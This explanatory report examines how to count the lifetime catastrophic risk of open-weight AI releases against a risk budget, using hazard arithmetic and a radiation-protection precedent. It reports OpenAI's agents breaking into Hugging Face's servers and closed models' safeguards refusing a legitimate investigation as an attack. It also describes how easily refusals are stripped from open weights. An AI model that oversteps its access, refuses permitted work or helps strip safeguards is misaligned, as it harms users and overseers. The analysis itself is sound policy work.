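# Accounting for the lifetime risk of open model weights and other AI releases that cannot be recalled

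## Open weights, risk budgets and the timing problem

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Once other people hold copies, the developer cannot withdraw it, and any risk it adds continues for as long as somebody uses it. Lifetime risk accounting is an attempt to quantify that future risk, chiefly the risk of mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, and to count it on the day of release against a limit fixed in advance. The risk from a model that stays on its provider's servers must be counted differently, because the provider can repair the model or switch it off when something goes wrong.

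### Weights, downloads and APIs

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The file can be very large. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It is too large to run on a home computer with one graphics card, but companies, universities and anyone with the money to rent enough machines from a cloud provider can run it.

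Anyone who has the file can use the model without asking permission. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose to change its behaviour. They can also connect it to other software and pass it on. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro's licence explicitly permits all of this, with extra conditions only for large commercial users. Some licences forbid certain uses, but those restrictions are only legal, and the model runs just as well for someone who breaks them.

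People often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, instead uses "open-weight", because developers usually withhold the training code and data. The distinction hardly matters for risk accounting, since someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights.

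The main alternative is API deployment. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send a request over the internet to a model on the provider's machines and receive an answer. The weights never leave the provider. Bengio and colleagues rank grades of access from most closed to most open: models that outsiders cannot use at all, models available through a single app, models available through an API, models that customers may fine-tune through the API, and then the grades at which the weights can be downloaded.

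The step onto the download rungs matters most for accounting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can still do before that step: update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor usage, or shut the system down entirely. None of these is possible afterward. Some of the protection in an API also comes from filters that the provider runs around the model, which are not part of the weights. When the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in autumn 2026, it warned that these protections do not carry over automatically to self-hosted copies, according to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

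### What exactly is irreversible

Bengio and colleagues state that open-weight releases are irreversible. The word "irreversible" covers three things here, which cause different problems for risk accounting.

- **Copies.** Nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library for AI models, can delete a page, and Bengio and colleagues think this does hinder many casual users, but a motivated person can still find the file rehosted elsewhere or on somebody's disk.
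- **Updates.** A provider that finds a flaw in an API model can fix it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and only the people who choose to install it get the correction. Someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.
- **Sight.** The developer cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own hardware. So it loses the information that would tell it whether its estimate of the risk was any good.

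The last of these gets less attention than the first, but it may be nearly as bad for a budget. A company that could not recall its product but could see how people used it would at least know how inaccurate its risk accounts were.

A developer can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. During those twelve days it could have patched or withdrawn the model, but it can no longer do so for the copies that others hold. Theft or a leak can also release weights against the developer's will, so a developer can withdraw an API model only while its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they describe security across the industry as uneven.

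The danger can end even if the file remains available, because attackers may move on to better models or defenders may fix the vulnerabilities that the model helped to exploit. But the developer no longer controls when that happens.

### Risk budgets

A risk budget is a limit on the total catastrophic risk that a set of activities may add over a stated period. Each activity uses up part of the limit. In the simple formal version given in *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on the continual estimation of AI risk, an organisation sets maximum allowable risks for its datasets, hardware and models, adds them to get a total budget B, and must keep its overall risk R at or below B.

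Regulators and developers often judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal risks from successive releases can compound into a substantial total, even if each release looked acceptable. For example, twenty releases that each add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe together add about 2%. A risk budget tracks this total, which testing each release separately would miss.

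The budget needs a unit, and the literature tends to measure risk per year. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers define a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. One of their examples is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They take the approach from older industries such as aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying.

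Yearly risk and lifetime risk are easy to confuse, and a limit that sounds strict per year can allow a large risk over a lifetime. If the chance of damage to critical infrastructure stayed at 10% a year for ten years, and each year were independent of the last, the chance of at least one such event over the decade would be about 65%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the standard conversion to AI catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe over a period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time added up over the whole period.

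This is tolerable for aircraft because the regulator can ground them. A grounded aeroplane accumulates no further flight hours or risk, so whoever controls the rate also controls the total. API deployment is fairly similar. But publishing weights is a single decision, after which the model's use and the resulting risk accumulate on other people's machines, unrecorded, for as long as those people like.

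The same difficulty affects budgets that work by continuous monitoring. *CENTRY* aims to determine "at every instant" how much of the budget each component consumes. That is sensible for an organisation that runs its own systems and can observe them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot measure consumption this way, and even if it learned that consumption had doubled, it would have no way to reduce it.

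As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to estimate the total future risk of an open-weight release and count it against a risk budget on the day of release. The parts of such a scheme exist separately in work on risk tolerance, hazard models and the misuse of open weights.

A decision about release also has to weigh the benefits against the charge. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they widen access and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example that supports the letter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified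 the work as an attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite seemed at least as likely. Where open models do help defenders prevent catastrophes, the accounts should subtract that effect from the charge. Other benefits, such as cheaper research, also need weighing, but a risk budget does not include them.

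### The timing problem

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is allowed to add up to a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, or 100 in 10,000. It finishes a model, tests it honestly and competently, and concludes that the model would add 2 in 10,000 over a year in the world as it stands that day. The developer records 2 in 10,000 in its ledger and publishes the weights.

In the second year, hobbyists find better ways to fine-tune the model, others write software that lets it use tools and retry failed steps, and hardware gets cheaper. The model now adds a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year. By the third year, step-by-step guides let many more people use these methods, and the figure is 10, although the weights have not changed. After three years the release has added about 17 in 10,000, but the developer's ledger still shows 2. If the annual risk then holds steady through the tenth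 year, this one release will have used 87 of the 100 units, while the developer will believe it has 98 left for other models.

If the same model were available only through an API, the provider could notice halfway through the second year that misuse was rising and withdraw it. The total would then stop at 4 or 5 in 10,000. The provider might not notice, or might not be willing to act, but the possibility of withdrawal still lowers the expected risk, so the API release should count less against the risk budget than the open-weight release.

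The release-day tests in this story were correct about the risk on that day, but it was a mistake to record that as the risk over the release's whole lifetime. Even for release day, passing the tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

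Moonshot's results give some idea of how much one set of weights can gain from later training. The Kimi blog's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, with substantially more computing power spent on training after the initial phase. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, and a version without those cuts reached 90.5%. Someone who counted K3 against a risk budget by its score on this test at release would therefore have counted about a third of the tasks, when further training on the same base could take it past four fifths.

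This evidence is only suggestive. Nobody has independently checked Moonshot's figures. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers along the way, and it has computing resources that few attackers could match. An outsider working on K3 would probably have gained less or taken longer. Still, the example shows that a model's score on release day can be far below what its weights will support.

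The problem is more pressing in late 2026 because open-weight models are strong. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December and estimated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) advertises that users can customise the model and run it on their own hardware. Older models stay in circulation after newer ones are released, so a risk budget for all open-weight models would have to count both K3 and K3.1 Pro, while allowing for attackers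 who switch from one to the other.

Three questions follow for anyone who wants to keep such a budget.

If a developer counts the risk measured on release day against its risk budget, it will count too little if people get more out of the weights later, and may count too much if better models or better defences soon make the weights irrelevant. To count lifetime risk instead, the developer has to forecast both and decide how many years to include.

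**When should the risk be counted?** Counting a model's entire lifetime risk at release uses up budget for harm that may never happen, and could block models that would have turned out harmless. Counting the risk year by year follows events more closely, but by the time each year's risk is counted, the developer can no longer do anything about the release that caused it. Past releases would also use up part of next year's budget before the year began.

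If the risk estimate was too high, the developer can return the unused part of the charge to its risk budget. If it was too low, an API provider can stop the overspend by restricting or withdrawing the model. A publisher of open weights has to make up the difference by giving up later releases, paying for defences against the model it has already published, or drawing on a reserve it set aside earlier.

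## Adding up risk over a release's lifetime

To count a release's future risk on the day of release, a developer has to combine the risk from many years into a single number. The standard method, which statisticians also use for machine failures and patient survival, is to estimate the risk at each moment and add up the estimates.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and probability

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. Added up from the day of release, it gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the hazard changes only once a year, H is an ordinary sum over n years:

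H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

If the hazard changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral.

In each short stretch of time, the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the length of the stretch. The chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe is therefore e^(−H), and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, the economist Li Gan converts a 75% probability into an H of about 1.386 in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

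When H is small, it nearly equals the probability of a catastrophe, so an H of 0.01 means a probability of 0.995%. Budget entries should still be in H, because adding probabilities overstates the combined risk. If two releases each have an H of 0.5, each alone has a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the probabilities gives 79%, but adding the H values gives 1, which the formula converts to the correct probability of 63%.

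Using probabilities would also make the risk counted against a release depend on what other people had already done. Suppose other AI systems have already committed the world to an H of 1 over the next decade. A new release with an H of 0.01 then raises the overall chance of catastrophe by only 0.37 percentage points, because in most futures the catastrophe happens anyway. In a world with no other risk, the same release would raise it by almost 1 percentage point. Probabilities would therefore count less risk against a release if the world was already dangerous, whereas in H the release counts as 0.01 in both cases. The limit can be set in H too (a 1% limit is an H of 0.01005), and then only the final total needs converting.

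### What the hazard rate consists of

For deliberate misuse, the hazard that a model adds is roughly a product of four things:

h(t) = N(t) × a(t) × Δp(t) × s(t)

N is the number of people who have access to the model and the means to attempt an attack. The attempt rate, a, is the number of attempts per person per year. Δp is the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and s is the share of successful attacks severe enough to count as a catastrophe. As an invented example, if N is one million, a is one in a million, Δp is half a percentage point and s is one in five, the hazard is 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

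All four quantities can change after release, so each depends on t. The formula also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts. If the model leads to attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried, the calculation has to compare the product of attempts and success rates with and without the model.

Expected deaths can be calculated by multiplying the hazard by the average number of deaths in a catastrophe. It is better to list the two figures separately in a ledger, though, because a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths and a 0.01% chance of 10 million have the same expected toll, but most people would not plan for them in the same way.

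Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the factors in a product like this for the threat of an individual or very small group engineering a virus and starting an epidemic. His six factors are the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would also succeed outside one, the rate at which such people turn to bioterrorism, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does.

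He then asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and his 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

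Most of the increase comes from the number of people involved. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and enough money, and about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He supposes that AI would raise the share of the biologists who could do the laboratory work from 20% to 40%, adding 30,000 people, and the share of the graduates from 1% to 11%, adding 2 million. Very few people in either group would ever want to make an attempt, but he also guesses that the rate of attempts per graduate would double.

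The factors are not independent either. Righetti estimates that about 16% of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would keep going for six months, and 8% for a year. So a model that helps only the few very persistent people adds little hazard, while one that brings the task within reach of people who give up after three months adds much more.

### An example: 0.1% a year

The calculations from here on use a starting hazard of 0.1% a year, which is close to an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He wrote in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

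Greenblatt compared a world with such open-weight models to one without them, where closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. He argued that most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought the open-weight models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" and cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

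The two figures don't quite match, because a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, not 100,000. To reach 100,000, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt does not explain the rest of the calculation, but he stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the average. Some pandemics would be far worse than COVID-19, and one attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

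Greenblatt calls the estimate "quite uncertain" and says it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He thought experts in the field would give a similar figure, but he cited no published model. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage and mostly don't use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that it is hard to be confident there are too few for even a small number of slightly competent attempts, which is all such a low probability requires.

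Later estimates are higher, though they concern smaller catastrophes. Righetti's figures imply an added hazard of about 0.9% a year for epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Neither study is specifically about open weights, but 0.1% a year still does not look like an alarmist starting estimate.

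Greenblatt's estimate covers all open-weight models at that level of ability together, so assigning 0.1% to a single release makes sense for the first one to reach the level, and later ones should add less. The estimate also doesn't subtract the benefits of release. Greenblatt thinks releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because outside researchers can use them to reduce the risk that humans lose control of AI, which he puts at roughly 30%. Cutting that risk by one percentage point would more than cancel ten years of a 0.1% hazard in the accounts. He does not estimate how large the cut would be, and says he would not campaign for such releases.

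Suppose a developer publishes a model whose hazard in the first year is 0.1%. The table shows three possible paths for the hazard over ten years. The growth and decline rates are illustrative, and the hazard changes once a year. The last column scales Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year with the hazard.

| Path of the hazard | Year 1 | Year 10 | H over ten years | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
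| Stays flat | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.010 | 1.0% | 1.0 million |
| Rises 30% a year | 0.1% | 1.06% | 0.043 | 4.2% | 4.3 million |
| Halves every two years | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.0033 | 0.33% | 0.33 million |

All three models start from the same hazard, but the highest lifetime risk is almost 13 times the lowest. If a developer may add at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, the flat path reaches that limit, the falling path reaches a third of it, and the rising path is more than four times the limit.

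The timing also differs. Almost 60% of the total comes in the last three years on the rising path, while more than half comes in the first two years on the falling path. A developer who reviewed the rising model after two years would have seen only about 5% of its eventual total.

H is 0.043 if the rising hazard steps up once a year and 0.049 if it grows continuously. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in growth rates, but two ledgers need to use the same convention before anyone can add them.

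### Risk that lasts and risk taken once

Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard, the kind discussed so far, builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is available. Step hazard arises when developers advance to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes.

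Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends ten months at one level of capability, at a state hazard of 0.1% a month, and then moves up a level at a one-off step hazard of 1%. The cumulative hazard is 0.01 from the wait plus 0.01 from the step, or 0.02. If the developer waits twenty months instead, the cumulative hazard from the wait doubles and the step hazard stays the same, for a total of 0.03. In Gan's model, the step hazard stops during a pause but the state hazard continues. Safety research during the pause can reduce both.

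The lifetime risk from publishing weights is almost entirely state hazard. The developer incurs the step hazard when it trains the model, whether or not it publishes the weights, so that risk should be counted under training. If one budget covers both training and release, it should count the step once. But publication can also help other developers take steps of their own. Greenblatt worries about releases that reveal important new training methods to competitors, and a full account of publication's risk would include that as a one-off addition.

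Gan's model needs one change to apply to open weights. Its state hazard comes from operating the current model, so when a developer moves to a stronger one, the old model's hazard drops out of the sum. That is reasonable for a company that retires old models from its servers. For open weights, the old model's hazard has to stay in the sum, less any reduction from attackers switching to the new model.

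### How many years to count

A constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.01 over ten years, 0.1 over a century and 1 over a thousand years, and the total keeps growing without limit. Unless the hazard falls quickly, a finite lifetime total requires a cut-off date, an event that ends the danger, or a discount on later years.

The next table applies them to the three example paths and lists the resulting values of H. The fourth column has no cut-off but assumes a 10% chance at the end of each year that some event removes the danger for good. The last column also has no cut-off, but counts each year 3% less than the year before.

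| Path of the hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 10% yearly chance of an end | 3% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Rises 30% a year | 0.0090 | 0.043 | 0.63 | no finite total | no finite total |
| Halves every two years | 0.0028 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |

**A cut-off** is the easiest rule to apply and audit, but it counts all risk after the cut-off as zero. This makes little difference on the falling path, where almost no risk remains by then. On the rising path, the first year left out carries a 1.4% risk, higher than any year counted, and extending the horizon from ten to twelve years would raise the total from 0.043 to 0.074. The choice of date therefore matters most where a budget is most needed, and a developer with a rising forecast has a strong incentive to choose a short horizon. A partial remedy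 is to record the final year's hazard beside the total, so that readers can see whether the risk was still rising at the cut-off.

On the rising path, the hazard also can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. By year twenty, it would be almost 15% a year from a single model. The supply of people willing to attempt an attack would probably run out well before then, and governments would almost certainly intervene. Anyone who assumes growth therefore needs to say what would stop it and when.

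Stopping the count at **an end event** is better justified than stopping at a date, because the event would remove the danger. Gan counts hazard only until AI can outperform top human experts at virtually everything, assuming that AI still under human control at that point could help keep its successors safe. An appendix considers what happens if the danger continues. For biological weapons, Greenblatt expects the risk to disappear entirely once defensive technology is much more advanced.

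Nobody knows when such an event will come, but assuming a yearly chance of one is enough to calculate the lifetime total. If that chance is 10%, a flat hazard of 0.1% a year has a lifetime total of 0.1% divided by 10%, or 0.010, the same as the ten-year figure. If the hazard rises 30% a year, the total is finite only if the yearly chance of an end is above 23%. With a smaller chance, the hazard grows faster than the possibility of an end reduces it.

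A usable end event would be one that an outsider can check. "When biodefence is adequate" would not qualify, because it would leave the developer to decide when its own liability stops. The event would also have to end the particular threat being accounted for. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, does nothing about cyberattacks.

**A discount** resembles the method economists use for future money. A 3% discount has the same arithmetic as a 3% yearly chance of an end event, but an end event lowers the charge because the deaths may not happen, while a pure discount lowers it because they happen later. It is hard to see why a pandemic in year nine should use up less of a safety budget than the same pandemic in year two. Discounting also doesn't solve the problem it is meant to solve. At 3%, it triples the flat path's charge compared with the ten-year cut-off and leaves the rising path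 with no finite total.

A fixed cut-off, with clearly defined events that can end the period sooner, seems the best of these options. The worked example uses ten years from release. Ten years is a convention, but it is long enough for a growth rate to show its effect, and forecasts about AI beyond that point would be close to guesswork. The years should run from each model's own release, because a budget that closed on a fixed date would count only one year of risk for a model released in its last year.

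### A precedent in radiation protection

Radiation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Someone who breathes in radioactive dust receives most of the dose later, as the material decays in the body, sometimes over many years. In Publication 103 (2007), the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations guide national regulators, says the whole expected dose should count against the limit for the year the person took in the material. For workers, the sum normally covers 50 years, which the ICRP chose as the rounded working life of a young person starting a job. For children, it runs to age 70. The period therefore depends on how long the person can be harmed, even if the material stays radioactive for longer.

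The matching quantity for discharges into the environment is the dose commitment. A nuclear plant's emissions in one year expose people for many years afterwards. ICRPaedia's *Dose commitment* defines the quantity as the average dose rate per person that results from a specified event, such as one year of discharges, added up over all future time. It assigns all the future dose to the event that causes it, as a lifetime charge does for a model's risk.

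The dose commitment from one year's discharge also equals the yearly dose that people eventually receive if the plant repeats that discharge every year. Suppose one year's discharge gives the average person 4 units of dose in the first year, 3 in the second, 2 in the third, 1 in the fourth and none after that, for a commitment of 10 units. If the plant makes the same discharge every year, the average person receives 4 units in the first year, 7 in the second (4 from the new discharge and 3 from the old one), 9 in the third and 10 in the fourth. The yearly dose then stays at 10, because each new discharge replaces one that has run out.

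Under constant discharges, the yearly dose rises toward the dose commitment from a single year's discharge. If dₖ is the dose that one year's discharge causes in its k-th year, people receive d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ in the n-th year of operation. As n grows, this sum approaches the sum of all the dₖ, which is the commitment.

Suppose a country's developers publish one model a year, and each model adds a hazard of 0.1% a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. If the hazards simply add, the country's yearly hazard is 0.1% in the first year, 0.2% in the second and 1.0% from the tenth year on. That 1.0% equals the lifetime risk of one year's releases, meaning the sum of the hazards they add over all ten years. A regulator that wants to keep the yearly hazard at or below 0.5% indefinitely can therefore limit each year's releases to a combined lifetime risk of 0.5%. If it instead waited until the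 yearly hazard reached 0.5%, the models already published would fill the limit, and it could allow no new release until one of them stopped adding to the hazard.

Argentina wrote its nuclear rules this way. *Limitation of Future Radiation Exposures* (Beninson, 1982) explains the calculation. The limit for a member of the public was 1 millisievert a year (the sievert is the unit of radiation dose). The regulator reserved half of that for everything other than nuclear power, including sources nobody had yet thought of. Of the remaining 0.5 millisieverts, it allowed 0.3 for the people most exposed to any one installation. The other 0.2 had to cover the accumulated discharges of all the other plants, present and future. The regulator assumed that nuclear capacity would eventually reach 5 kilowatts per person and that the industry might last 500 years, which gave a maximum commitment of 40 person-sieverts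 for each gigawatt-year of electricity.

Because of the rule, the designers of Argentina's third nuclear plant had to include equipment to retain carbon-14, which the country's type of reactor produces and which stays in the environment for a very long time. In a discussion after the talk, one participant asked why the regulator had chosen 50%, and Beninson replied that it was a matter of judgment. Another thought the method far too simple and wanted a forecast based on the actual sites of future plants. Beninson answered that nobody can predict where plants will be over several centuries, but that energy use per person is easier to project. The same may be true of open weights. Forecasting which model an attacker will use in eight years is hopeless, but it may be possible to roughly estimate how many people will be able to run a capable one.

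### Cutting the sum short

Beninson's 500-year truncation leaves out any later dose. Public Health England also tabulated doses from British nuclear sites over 500 years. There is a good mathematical reason to truncate if the activity will end. If the plant in the example above closes after two years, the yearly dose peaks at 7 units, the sum of the first two years of the commitment, because the later years of one discharge never coincide with the early years of a new one. The right cut-off for calculating the peak yearly dose is therefore how long the discharges continue.

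Another reason is distrust of totals that cover very long periods. Before the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, some members of a committee at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had called it "somewhat problematic" to add up very small doses over extremely large populations and long periods. The ICRP went further, saying that calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided", because the calculation assumes that harm stays proportional to dose at levels where nobody can measure any harm. It advised regulators to state the time period and range of doses in any such total, and to ask when, where and by whom the doses are received. It added that giving less weight to doses in the distant future "could be considered", provided that the weighting was transparent.

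The campaign group NIRS objected that the ICRP claimed to know too little to estimate cancers from low doses, yet still judged which doses were acceptable.

Only part of the criticism carries over to AI. The doubt about whether tiny doses cause any harm does not, because a pandemic would be just as bad whether its probability was 0.1% or 10%. The complaint about distant years applies in full. A hazard of one in a million a year for 10,000 years has the same H as 0.1% a year for ten years, but it would be absurd to give the two equal weight in a decision about releasing a model, because nobody can claim to know a model's hazard in the year 9000. The ICRP's advice to show how a total divides up over time is worth copying, and a lifetime charge with a separate figure for each year would do that.

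### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector can convert an intake of radioactive material into a dose by looking up reference values that the ICRP treats as fixed between occasional revisions. No equivalent table exists for AI models, so two honest assessors could assign very different lifetime risks to the same release.

The harm from discharges is also easier to add up than the risk from models, because carbon-14 from a second plant does not make the first plant's any less harmful. Attackers may mostly switch from one open-weight model to the next, in which case the country that publishes one model a year would end up with a yearly hazard below 1.0%.

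The biggest difference is that radioactive material decays at a known rate, while the hazard from a model may grow as people find ways to get more out of it. Truncating the sum is safe when the hazard only declines, but it can understate the peak when the hazard grows. Suppose developers publish one model a year for three years, and each model's hazard starts at 0.1% a year, rises 30% a year for ten years and then ends. The truncated sum covers the first three years of one model's hazard and gives a peak of 0.4% a year. The actual peak is 2.5%, about six times as high. It comes in the tenth year, seven years after the last release, when the three models are in their tenth, ninth and eighth years.

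## What raises the risk after release

A published file of weights never changes, so any growth in its hazard has to come from what people do with it. The rising path in the ten-year example assumed that the hazard grows by 30% a year. Because the hazard is the product of the number of people able to use the model (N) and the help it gives each attempt (Δp), it would grow that fast if each of these grew by only 14% a year.

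People can raise these factors by removing a model's refusals, training it further, connecting it to tools, using more computation on each task, or making it cheaper to run. Some of these changes happen almost at once and then stop, while others could continue for years, so a forecast has to treat them separately.

### Removal of refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The effect of that training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can undo it.

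The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism gave models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make, and scored how consistently they refused on a scale out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta published in 2024, scored 97 in its original form, and a copy altered to remove its refusals scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, which covers the same research, reports that people remove refusals from new open-weight models within days of release.

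The test behind the drop from 97 to 3 measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could act on it, so the drop is not an estimate of Δp. A model without refusals can still provide only the information it has, and a small model from 2024 may have too little to help much with a mass-casualty attack.

Removing refusals also can't raise the risk further once the model refuses nothing, so this source of growth runs out quickly. If removal takes days, its whole effect on Δp belongs in the first year's hazard. A developer who tests the version that still refuses, and expects the protection to wear off gradually, will underestimate even the first year's hazard.

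The number of people who can get a version of an open model without its refusals keeps growing after release. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR/WXXI News, 2026), the head of an AI security company says that removing refusals used to take a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

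10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people uploaded 3,471 original models with refusals removed to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Until late 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. Then someone published a program that automates the removal of refusals, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Deleting an original does little to limit access because copies remain in separate accounts and on other sites.

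Other counts are higher because they define the models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598, with new ones rising from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Its most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original Mistral release, so the count evidently includes models that nobody had to strip of safeguards. CBS News reported more than 29,000 for late September 2026, but that figure covers every repository that advertises a model as uncensored. These totals are not comparable, though each source that tracked the numbers over time found a steep rise.

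That rise should not go straight into the hazard, because the thousandth stripped copy of a model probably adds almost nothing to N, while a simple installer may add a lot. 10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the spread of easier ways to install them.

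Removing refusals might also raise the attempt rate, a. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully encourage users who describe violent plans, and that this could draw in isolated people. He gave no figure for the effect.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The other changes make a model more capable, but they are hard to compare because researchers test each one on different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for post-training enhancements, the techniques that improve a model after its initial training. If a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

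One example compares two models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on mathematical word problems, one with about 6.7 billion parameters and the other with 175 billion. The smaller model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy of it, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This beat the larger model working without a judge. Both models had seen the same amount of text in training, so the larger one took about 26 times as much computation to train (175 divided by 6.7). The gain from generating and judging many solutions was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

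Often no such pair of models exists, and the gain has to be estimated from a trend line. In another example, a better way of training the judge raised the score on a mathematics test by 8 percentage points. A model trained with roughly 200 times the computation of a smaller model scored 20 points higher than it. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, an 8-point rise corresponds to multiplying computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8. By the same trend line, a technique equivalent to 5 times the computation would add about 6 points on that test, and one equivalent to 25 times would add about 12.

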